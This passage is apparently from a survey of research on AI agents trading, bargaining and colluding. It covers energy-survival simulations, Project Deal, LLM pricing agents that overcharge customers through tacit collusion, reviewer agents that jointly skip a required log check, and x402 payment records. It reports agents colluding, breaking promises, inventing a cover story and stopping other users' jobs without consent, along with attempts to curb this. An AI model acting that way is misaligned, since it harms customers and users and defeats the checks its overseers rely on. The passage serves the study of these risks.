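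Most of the 86 transfers were small, and the average was about 1.6 units. Together they moved 135 units, a seventh of what the agents earned from tasks. In 34 cases the recipient could not have paid the next daily charge without help. The transfer was large enough to cover it in 32 of these cases, and 30 recipients were still active the day after. This looks more like mutual aid than trade, and some of it may have been plain generosity.

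Loans and political bargains come closer to exchange. Zhang and Shang counted a loan only if messages described the energy as a debt and a transfer in the opposite direction followed within a day. They counted a vote as traded for work only if a candidate promised a task in return for the vote, received the vote, won, and then assigned the task. They needed these rules because a simpler search of the messages had counted requests and hypothetical offers as promises.

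| Type of world | Worlds | Transfers | Loans | Promises of work | Promises kept | Votes traded for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader assigns the tasks | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Elected leader has no power | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral words for political terms | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy has no consequences | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 5 |

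Many promises went unkept because the candidate lost the election and had no tasks to give. Zhang and Shang found only two clear breaches. In one broken bargain, an agent offered another a task slot and first pick of the task category in return for support. The first agent won, gave the three tasks to others, and then admitted that it had broken its promise.

### What real power over work changed

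The first two rows of the table give the main comparison. Both types of world held the same elections, but in one the winner assigned the day's tasks, and in the other the software assigned them at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. They averaged the coefficients for tasks received and energy held over all days.

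Giving the leader real power raised this measure by 0.085 overall, by 0.122 for GPT agents and by 0.047 for DeepSeek agents. To test whether this was chance, Zhang and Shang compared the result with all 400 ways of relabelling the worlds within each model family. About 10 of the 400 gave a difference at least as large, a p-value of 0.025, which just met the threshold they had registered in advance.

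Inequality in energy rose by 0.15, while inequality in the number of tasks rose by only 0.02. Leaders assigned more work to themselves, and since tasks yielded different amounts of energy, they could have gained by choosing the higher-yielding ones without taking many more tasks than the others. But fewer days passed with work unassigned, and the longest period any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter on average.

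No agent promised work in the worlds with a powerless leader, where none had any to offer. Agents bargained over access when one of them gained control of something the others needed and could not simply buy. The scheduling agent in the invented case of the lenient code review has the same kind of power.

The last three rows report tests of why the agents behaved as they did. Removing the sentence that told them to survive made little difference to transfers or mutual aid, and neither did replacing political words with neutral symbols. Zhang and Shang conclude that the working rules of a world matter more than its vocabulary. The loans don't fit this conclusion well, because the four worlds used as the reference for these tests had 12 of the study's 20 loans, while each of the groups with changed wording had only one. Either lending did depend on the wording or, perhaps more likely, it came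 in bursts, since two GPT worlds account for all 12 loans.

In the final test, agents could still see and transfer their energy balances, but running out no longer had any effect, and every agent reached day 25. Transfers fell from 41 in the reference worlds to 1. Agents still competed for work, making 36 promises of tasks, trading five votes and contesting 89 elections.

Different models account for the two changes in these totals, so the totals don't show the same agents turning from helping each other to politics. GPT agents account for 39 of the 40 transfers that disappeared. The increase in promises came entirely from DeepSeek agents, which had made hardly any transfers in the first place. Because nobody dropped out, there were also more elections in which to make promises. The finding that bargaining over work can continue without any threat to survival still holds, but it is based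 on only two DeepSeek worlds.

### Why credit appeared where money did not

Zhang and Shang's agents faced an easier problem than Imas and Krishnan's, which may explain why only they seemed to succeed. Every agent needed energy, and agents could divide it and send it to anyone, so it already served most of the functions of money. A lender only had to trust one borrower to repay, and the repayment would be in energy, which the lender could certainly use.

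An IOU for one of Imas and Krishnan's goods is useful only to the agent that wants that good, unless others expect to pass it on. These IOUs can become money only if many agents change their behaviour together. The first agent to accept an IOU it cannot use risks being left with it, even if it knows that money would help everyone.

Trading votes for work was easier still, because under the rules every candidate needed votes and any voter who needed energy wanted a task. The two sides also met again in the next election, so a leader who broke a promise could lose support.

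The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Neither reports an agent paying a third agent with a promise it had received from a second. Each loan in Zhang and Shang's study ended within a day, between the same two agents. So far, the experiments support the claim that language-model agents can make deals in pairs when each has something the other needs, but they give no example of such agents creating a currency.

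Agents might still settle on a common money with more time. The simple programs that Marimon and colleagues studied in 1990 had about 1,000 periods of rewarded trial and error to settle on one. An agent that only reads a history of past rounds has much less opportunity to adjust.

### What a small sealed world leaves out

None of these worlds had an overseer the agents could bypass. The software recorded every transfer and message, and there was no approved route that cost more than a private one. The experiments can therefore show that agents trade without being scripted to, but they can't show whether agents prefer unrecorded trade. A researcher could test for that preference by offering agents the same swap through a logged channel with a small fee and a free unlogged channel, then varying the fee.

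The agents also used tools that the researchers had built for them, such as Zhang and Shang's transfer function and election. Their use of these tools does not show whether agents without a payment tool would turn a shared file into a ledger of debts.

The stakes are artificial as well. Few company agents today would shut down if they didn't earn enough to cover their computing time, because the operator pays for it. In this respect they are more like the agents with symbolic energy than the ones struggling to survive. If the comparison holds, they will probably lend little to each other and bargain more over queues, permissions and assignments. The comparison is imperfect, though, because company agents rarely hold elections and they answer to principals who can replace them.

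Zhang and Shang found eight votes traded for work across 24 worlds. This shows that such bargains can occur, but eight is too few to estimate how often they would occur elsewhere or with other models.

### A town with money already in it

A larger and longer simulation removes some of these limits, though it gives the agents much more to start with. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 language-model agents in a model of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents could work shifts, buy food, pay one another and, if they owned a business, set its prices and wages. Money and prices already existed when the simulation began. Most of the 91 runs lasted two simulated weeks, and one lasted 26 weeks.

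The researchers first varied the number of tourists. With 12 times as many arrivals, business revenue rose to 4.62 times its earlier level. 50 percent more businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. Wages hardly changed. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 items for sale, regardless of the number of tourists.

In a second test, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, those agents still held 96.7 percent of the money, so they had spent far less than the 20 to 50 percent that is typical of human households. Agents with money, shops and a way to pay each other did not necessarily trade much.

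The experiment's design partly explains this lack of change. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they made the starting prices sticky and did not test whether a simple reminder to owners would have changed wages. The platform also limited how many conversations an agent could join, which was the main reason that between 94 and 97 percent of invitations to talk failed. Agents therefore had few chances to negotiate, so the town is a poor place to look for private arrangements.

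Two other results are relevant to the smaller experiments. Replacing the main language model, a version of Qwen, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers measured. Median wealth, for instance, fell by 23 percent. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but the researchers had only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed one. Losing memory would probably have affected the economy if agents in the town had relied on favours and reputation.

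The length of a run affected the findings too. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, though only five runs lasted that long. Practices that develop slowly, such as the use of a common currency, could easily be missing from a simulation that stops after 25 days.

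### Real goods and real owners

Of these experiments, Anthropic's staff marketplace, mentioned in the previous section, supplied its agents with the most: a place to trade, dollars and people with things to sell. Unlike every simulation, it also had principals who had to live with the result. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Each agent had a budget of 100 dollars. The software called on the agents in random order in a Slack channel, where they advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language. No employee could step in or approve a sale.

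The agents agreed on 186 deals from over 500 listed items. One person received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Two agents arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog for free, and one of the agents invented a story about moving house while arranging it.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals did not count. In two of these, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus agents on average sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference.

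The employees did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A principal with a complete record of a purchase may therefore still not realise that a better agent would have got a better price.

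Project Deal meets the consequence test and the approval test, but it was not a shadow economy, because the whole negotiation took place in a channel that Anthropic had set up and could read. Anthropic points out that it was a friendly market among colleagues who had volunteered. Agents working for rival companies may behave differently.

One agent spent 3 dollars on 19 ping-pong balls, which it described as a present for itself. The employee it represented had told it to buy itself a gift for less than 5 dollars, and the agent chose the ping-pong balls. Someone who saw only the payment and the delivery could easily mistakenly think the agent was buying something for its own enjoyment.

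## Experiments on collusion between agents

The agents in the trading experiments gave each other goods, energy or votes. Agents can also exchange restraint, as when two sellers each keep their price high as long as the other does, or two reviewers judge each other's work leniently. This is collusion, meaning coordination that benefits the agents while harming customers or principals or breaking the rules the agents were given.

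Collusion can make a customer overpay by 30 cents without the two sellers paying each other anything, so there is no payment between them to trace. Every price may be on record, but any understanding between the sellers lies in how each would react if the other cut its price. If neither does, the log contains no such reaction. Collusion can therefore meet the record test even in a market where everyone can see the prices.

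### The pricing game

Most researchers reuse a market that four economists, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, studied in 2020. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 dollar each to make. In every round they choose their prices at the same time, and a formula divides the customers between them. In the version that Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used, a seller that charges p against a rival that charges r sells this many units:

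100 × e^(4(2−p)) / (e^(4(2−p)) + e^(4(2−r)) + 1)

The cheaper seller gets more customers but never all of them, and the 1 at the end of the formula stands for people who buy from neither seller. The agents see past prices and their own sales and profits, but they cannot see the formula or send each other messages.

If both sellers charge 1.47 dollars, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. This is the competitive price, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. A single owner of both products would charge 1.93 dollars for each, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits per round:

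| Prices | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
| Seller 1 cuts to $1.66, seller 2 stays at $1.93 | $41 | $20 |

The price cut earns seller 1 about 7 dollars extra in that round. If seller 2 responds by charging 1.47 dollars from then on, seller 1 can do no better than match that price, and earns about 11 dollars less per round than before the cut. The threat of this response keeps both prices high if the sellers value the next round's profit at about 40 percent or more of the current round's. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers reach such an outcome without discussing it.

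### From GPT-4 to the 2026 replications

Calvano and colleagues trained pricing programs with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. The programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts, but Q-learning programs need long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that a language model could keep prices high without any training for the task.

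In an experiment Garra recounts, researchers gave GPT-4 the last 100 rounds of market history and its own notes, and ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion. The first ended with an instruction not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. Under the first prompt, they were often close to the monopoly price and sometimes above it.

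Fish and colleagues also reset finished markets to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. When they ran those rounds again, the agent charged more, so the notes had at least some influence on the price.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a weaker result. Under the profitability prompt, 76 percent of the markets ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. Under the prompt that mentioned undercutting, which differed by only a sentence or two, the average price was below the competitive level, so there was no apparent collusion.

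*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes agents like those of Fish and colleagues in a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Standard learning algorithms usually end at the competitive price in this market, but the language models could keep prices above it, depending on how a firm had deployed them and which rivals they faced.

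In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let three sellers in a market of this kind broadcast messages to each other over ten rounds. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and three of five with a patient personality added as well. With only five runs per condition, even the difference between none and three could be due to chance.

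### Which differences between sellers lower prices

Real sellers differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-4 do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same pricing game but varied one difference between the agents at a time, running each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents used a version of DeepSeek-R1 small enough to run locally. Two "patient" agents, whose prompts told them to value future profit almost as much as present profit, settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level. Two agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled on the competitive price.

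A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one ended 10 percent above the competitive price. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, they ended 7 percent above it. The patient agent never settled against a Q-learning program, and prices ended 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. The language model kept its price steady to invite cooperation, but the Q-learning program jumped between prices and did not respond. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. A larger and a smaller model settled 21 percent above the competitive price, with the smaller one following the larger one, but they took more than twice as long to get there.

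*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that nearly all research on colluding algorithms covers only two sellers, while theory predicts that collusion becomes harder with more firms. Keppo and colleagues tested up to five sellers. They measured every result against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Because the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, the last two columns use their demand formula to correct for this.

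| Patient sellers | Average price | Rise over $1.47 | Competitive price for this many sellers | Rise over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly what a single owner of all three products would have. With five sellers, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds, so Keppo and colleagues are right that collusion gets harder in a crowded market. But customers still paid about 15 percent too much, which the original 3 percent figure does not show.

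Keppo and colleagues also ran a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Two patient agents ended up charging 57 percent more than the competitive price. Unequal patience still reduced this markup to 36 percent and unequal data to 42 percent, but markups of that size make "fragile" a less convincing description of the collusion.

### High prices without a cartel

The two patient GPT-5-mini agents also charged an oddly high price of 2.31 dollars, well above the monopoly price. At that price the formula gives each about 24 dollars a round, barely more than the 22 dollars they would earn by competing and far less than the 34 dollars they would earn at the monopoly price. Sellers who had worked out how to exploit their customers would have charged less.

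Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that prices alone cannot prove collusion, because a cartel depends on its members punishing anyone who cheats. To test for punishment, they make an exact copy of a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63 in the copy. A rival that maximises its current profit also lowers its price, by 29 to 44 percent of the cut, so only a stronger response counts as punishment.

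When a rival cut its price in the pricing game, Q-learning programs lowered theirs by 1.3 times as much. Of nine language-model agents that worked from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, by matching it. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Several other agents' prices seemed to depend little on the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied all sums of money by ten, which should make no difference, six of seven agents changed their prices relative to the benchmarks.

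The agents' statements did not reliably predict their behavior. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses, but none of them retaliated. It is therefore risky to treat an agent's notes about avoiding a price war as proof of collusion, even though Fish and colleagues showed that such notes can raise prices.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model against two kinds of scripted rival. The model learned to keep its price high against a rival that copied its last price, but it never learned to punish undercutting. It learned to match each cut when the rival kept undercutting. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about 2 dollars and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so an observer who saw only prices and profits could not have told them apart. Only the pairs that had learned to match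 cuts made undercutting unprofitable, and only in four of nine training runs.

The test could also miss collusion by a seller that punishes only repeated cheating, because it forces a price cut for a single round. It needs a market that researchers can copy, which rules out most real ones.

Language models can also miss the competitive price for reasons unrelated to collusion. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, recreated a 1962 experiment in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers call out offers. The competitive price was 2.00 dollars, and the human traders had reached an average of 2.03 by the fifth round. In that round, markets of Gemini agents averaged 2.24 dollars, GPT-5.4 mini agents 2.13 and GPT-5.4 agents 1.82. The Gemini figure alone might have looked like collusion among sellers. Many GPT-5.4 agents improved their offers by a cent at a time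 and never closed a deal.

Cahyono (2026) had the same difficulty in *Sticky Collusion* when he tested whether replacing a colluding seller restores competition. New GPT-6-Luna agents started near the highest price their prompt allowed, which was above the monopoly price, so replacing the colluders raised prices. Without a competitive starting point, Cahyono could not use the result.

The pricing experiments show that language models can overcharge customers without any instruction to collude. They are much weaker evidence that the agents have an arrangement with each other. The size of the effect is also hard to extrapolate to real markets, where costs change, new sellers enter and companies can override prices.

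### Attempts to bring prices down

Garra tested three interventions, with seven markets for each prompt. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted damages from the agents' profits, based on the size and duration of their overcharging. The agents saw their profits fall but never learned why. The third added another seller, which chose prices at random around $1.47.

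| Intervention | Price with the profitability prompt | Price with the undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Hidden damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Extra seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

Under the profitability prompt, the warning removed more than half of the overcharge, and the damages removed most of it. The extra seller had the largest effect, but part of that effect was ordinary competition, and a regulator using this intervention would have to put a real business into the market. There was no overcharge to remove under the undercutting prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the interventions work there.

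A direct instruction had a much stronger effect on GPT-5-mini. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost and well below the competitive price. The agents seem to have followed the instruction without working out what a competitive seller would charge. Firms that profit from high prices have little reason to add such an instruction, and outsiders would struggle to check whether they had.

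### Two reviewers who waived a rule

Agents inside one organisation can collude on things other than prices. Cahyono's main experiment is closer to the invented case of the lenient code review. It uses an environment from Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in which two agents each inspect a piece of code for bugs and then judge each other's work. The rules require each agent to read the complete log of how the other did its work before accepting that work.

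Under this rule, the agents must reject all work, because a log is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters. But an agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict matches the true quality of the work, and the work is usually good. New agents reject at first, then gradually begin to accept short summaries. Shi and colleagues saw both agents do this in 94 percent of runs across ten models.

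For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents once both agents in a pair had accepted each other's work twice. He then replayed each history with one change. The figures are the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
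| Agents told that the reward has ended | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each breach | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the breach | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward ended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both memories wiped, reward ended | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude. The agents needed the reward to start colluding, but in these runs their memory of it was enough to keep them colluding.

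Replacing one agent was a poor way to stop collusion while the reward continued. Within five episodes, the pair had accepted each other's work at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, this happened in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs, so the remaining agent made collusion return faster for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. Using a different model for the new agent did not prevent collusion from returning either.

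Fixing the rule stopped the collusion most reliably. Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faults in one agent's work. The agents that had colluded before accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This suggests that a company whose reviewing agents have started to skip a check should first find out whether they can perform it.

It is less clear that the two agents were doing each other a favour, and their behaviour looks more like a shared shortcut than a conspiracy. An agent that accepts good work earns points whatever its partner does. After the reward ended and a newcomer rejected everything, the remaining agents still accepted between 56 and 99 percent of the newcomer's work. Agents trading favours would normally stop once one side stopped returning them. In a side test, GPT-6-Luna agents always truthfully told an auditor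 that the log had not arrived, although lying would have saved their partner 10 points.

Hidden damages reduced collusion in Garra's experiment but a hidden penalty did not in Cahyono's, probably because Garra's pricing agents had 300 rounds to adjust a price and Cahyono's reviewers had only four episodes. The findings also depend on the task. When pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had ended stopped nearly all the collusion, though Cahyono had only five such pairs.

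### Favours in a queue

Huang and colleagues found a clearer swap in an experiment with one shared processor. Three agents each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. After finishing a stage, an agent could move one other agent to the front of the queue before going to the back itself.

In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage to move C ahead of B, and it never helped B. C did the same for A in four trials, and in some logs the agents described each other as allies. When this was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 hours, and B could not finish its job. A fee of 80 dollars made the alliance temporary.

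No money passed between A and C, and anyone checking the queue would have seen only permitted moves. In this respect the trade resembles the scheduling agent's side of the lenient code review. But the rules left little else to do with a free favour, and the alliance was not a pure loss for the group, because it let two agents finish, though at B's expense. If all three had kept their places, they would have used 18 cheap hours on their first stages, and none could have afforded the second.

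### Harm without any agreement

Agents that share a resource can also leave their principals worse off without coordinating. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents that each served one user against a single coordinating agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

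In the computing setting, 4 to 16 researchers each wanted more work done than the shared budget allowed. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, while an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. In the largest teams, many agents never acted at all, and no agent took charge of prioritizing the jobs.

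GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a better total could come at one user's expense. This behavior is nearly the opposite of collusion, but a user whose job is stopped may be as badly off as a customer facing a cartel.

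The comparison favours the coordinator, which sees every user's request at once. Rival companies would rarely give one agent that much information. But Paliskara and colleagues found that modest changes could help teams of separate agents. Claude teams in groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator after gaining a leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to put the most valuable work first. In the clinic, clearer instructions on booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent.

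Group orders often failed simply because the agent placing the order checked out before it received another agent's message, such as one passing on a user's request for only a side dish. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the block.

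## What payment records show about agents paying agents

Payment records offer evidence from outside the laboratory. For x402 they are public, because each payment normally ends as a transfer on a blockchain. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that count from the analytics firm Chainalysis and presents it as rapid growth in payments by AI agents. But a high count does not necessarily mean a lot of trade, because anyone can open two wallets and send money between them.

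In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by examining x402 payments on Base, the blockchain with the most x402 traffic, over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth a total of 44.1 million dollars, an average of 32 cents each. About 85 percent of the payments went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same cluster, a group of wallets linked by shared funding or similar traces.

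### Finding the payments and the payers

An x402 payment appears on the blockchain only as a signed USDC transfer, with nothing to mark it as x402. People also use signed transfers for other purposes, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats its count as an upper limit.

Ling and colleagues counted a transfer only if it carried the marker that the USDC software produces when someone uses a signed authorisation, and if one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. Looser rules give very different totals.

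| Rule for counting | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All USDC sent by any address that ever submitted a signed transfer | not given | $42.3 billion |
| All signed transfers | 140.3 million | $772 million |
| Signed transfers submitted by a known facilitator | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

Dropping the facilitator condition would add only 3.6 million payments but 728 million dollars, mostly in a few very large transfers. The list of facilitators came from the data company Allium and the website x402scan, which agreed on 29 of the 30 names.

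Ling and colleagues identified each payer by the wallet that signed the payment authorisation, and found 491,587 paying wallets and 116,781 receiving wallets. The blockchain lists the facilitator's address as the sender, because a facilitator submits each payment. Counting sender addresses would therefore have given a total of 129 buyers.

### Why honest customers look like fakes

Traders sometimes buy from themselves to make a market look busy, which is called wash trading. To detect it, investigators usually look for activity at all hours, identical round amounts, and many accounts first funded by the same source, which are signs that work when honest customers are people.

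Identical payments repeated all night are weak evidence of wrongdoing, because an honest agent may pay a tenth of a cent for each request it makes. Shared funding is also weak evidence, because a company that hosts agents for thousands of customers may fill all their wallets from one treasury. Investigators of exchanges can also look for odd prices, but a plain transfer has no bids and offers to compare it with.

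Ling and colleagues therefore judged whether a payment reflected a real sale mainly by where the money ended up. There may have been a sale if the money reached somebody outside the payer's control, but the payment is no evidence of a sale if the money went back to whoever supplied it.

Suppose an operator splits 100 dollars among ten wallets. Each wallet sends its share to an eleventh, the hub, one cent at a time, which takes 10,000 payments in total. The hub then returns the 100 dollars to the operator, who starts again. After 40 rounds, the blockchain records 400,000 of these payments, worth 4,000 dollars, and the operator still has the original 100.

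To find such circles, Ling and colleagues mapped three kinds of transfer around the busiest recipients: x402 payments, the money that first filled the paying wallets, and the money that hubs sent onward. They then grouped wallets into linked clusters by two rules:

- The wallets got their money from the same source, and that source funded almost nobody outside one group of payers and its hub. This condition keeps the customers of a large exchange from ending up in one cluster.
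- The wallets' addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. For example, two random addresses have the same last six characters about once in 17 million pairs.

Finally, they classified each payment by its sending and receiving wallets. A payment is fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if both wallets belong to a cluster that no money ever left. It is internal if both wallets belong to the same cluster but some money has left that cluster. All other payments are unattributed. Ling and colleagues never call a payment genuine, because blockchain records cannot prove that.

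### What the payments turned out to be

| Type of payment | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal to a linked cluster | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% | 63 cents |

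Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. They made about 21 payments a second for two weeks, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Self-payments account for roughly 23 million of the 44 million dollars recorded, or over half. The rest of the fictitious payments came from four closed clusters. Their hubs handled 779,489 dollars, none of which left the clusters.

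The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. Its 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one hub, which received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the original funder. Only $6,917 went elsewhere. Another cluster made 8.9 million payments, most of them from four wallets, and 1,139 of the 8.9 million reached an outsider.

The operators could do this cheaply because the facilitators paid the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate those fees at 355,583 dollars for all 136.7 million payments, about a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample, is 142,996 dollars, or a tenth of a cent per payment. Operators may also gain from a high payment count, since public websites rank services by number of payments and promoters of some crypto tokens cite payment volume.

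The internal payments are harder to judge than the fictitious ones. Ling and colleagues sometimes describe them as operators paying their own addresses, but their criteria do not establish that one party controls a whole cluster. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents could produce a similar pattern, and they cite lnpay's product page to document how such companies work. If lnpay's customers paid it by card, and it circulated the same dollars between wallets to track their usage, the blockchain records would look much as they do.

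Such payments would still not be 31.6 million sales between independent parties. The main result also does not depend on the lnpay cluster, without which fictitious and internal payments would still make up 61.90 percent of the total. If Ling and colleagues were wrong about every cluster supported only by evidence of shared funding, the figure would be 72.38 percent.

### How much independent trade there could be

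Excluding fictitious payments, at most 20.26 million dollars could be independent trade. Excluding internal payments as well lowers the maximum to 12.8 million.

Ling and colleagues' lower figure is 187,861 dollars, which includes only unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue of things to buy over x402. The upper figure is 108 times as large. The two figures are equivalent to 670 and 72,000 dollars a day.

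The lower figure is not a strict minimum. A seller could have bought from itself through wallets that the clustering rules failed to link, and such purchases would count as independent. But $12.6 million in unattributed money went to recipients outside the catalogue, some of which may be real businesses that sell privately. Ling and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Ling and colleagues also tried to judge the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers as independent, manufactured or unclear, and statistical models trained on those labels classed 87.82 percent of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This is weak evidence, because the labellers could not check their answers and, as Ling and colleagues themselves argue, honest agents behave like scripts. The study's upper and lower figures exclude this result.

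### Many listings, few sales

The catalogue suggests a much larger market than the sales do. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they directed payment to only 811 wallets. Of those wallets, 624 had ever received an x402 payment, and 249 had received at least $10 in total. The median total among the 624 was $3.96, which a seller could reach by testing its own service.

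Two sellers posted 77 percent of the listings, apparently from templates, and together earned about $2,234, or 11 cents per listing. Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts in the catalogue, and 474 responded with a request for payment. The others may have been offline or needed a different kind of request.

Hardly anyone used the form of x402 in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. It appeared in 259 listings, and in 185 of them the wallet had never made or received a payment on Base. One might expect agents with varying needs to use this option, so its rarity suggests that most payments were for simple requests at a fixed price.

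### Hubs instead of a marketplace

In a machine-to-machine economy, many wallets would both earn and spend. An agent that sold translations might use the money to buy searches from a second agent, which would buy computing time from a third. Ling and colleagues found little of this in the x402 network. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that every pair of trading wallets pays each other, the network scored 0.025. Each hub received payments from many wallets, and a typical pair of large hubs had no payers in common.

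A legitimate service that charges per request would also have many payers and pay none of them back, so this pattern does not prove that the payments were fake. It is evidence against the idea that agents were using x402 to trade with one another, though. Most of the payments that might be real look like software buying from a web service.

Activity by time of day shows a similar pattern. Payers of catalogue services were mostly active during one part of the day, while payers in the fictitious and internal groups were active at a nearly constant rate. On the scale Ling and colleagues used, where 0 means no daily rhythm, the median was 0.79 for payers of catalogue services, 0.12 for payers in internal clusters and 0.08 for fictitious payers. The payers most likely to be real customers seem to follow human working hours, perhaps because people start the tasks. An agent that worked independently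 around the clock would score closer to the fictitious payers.

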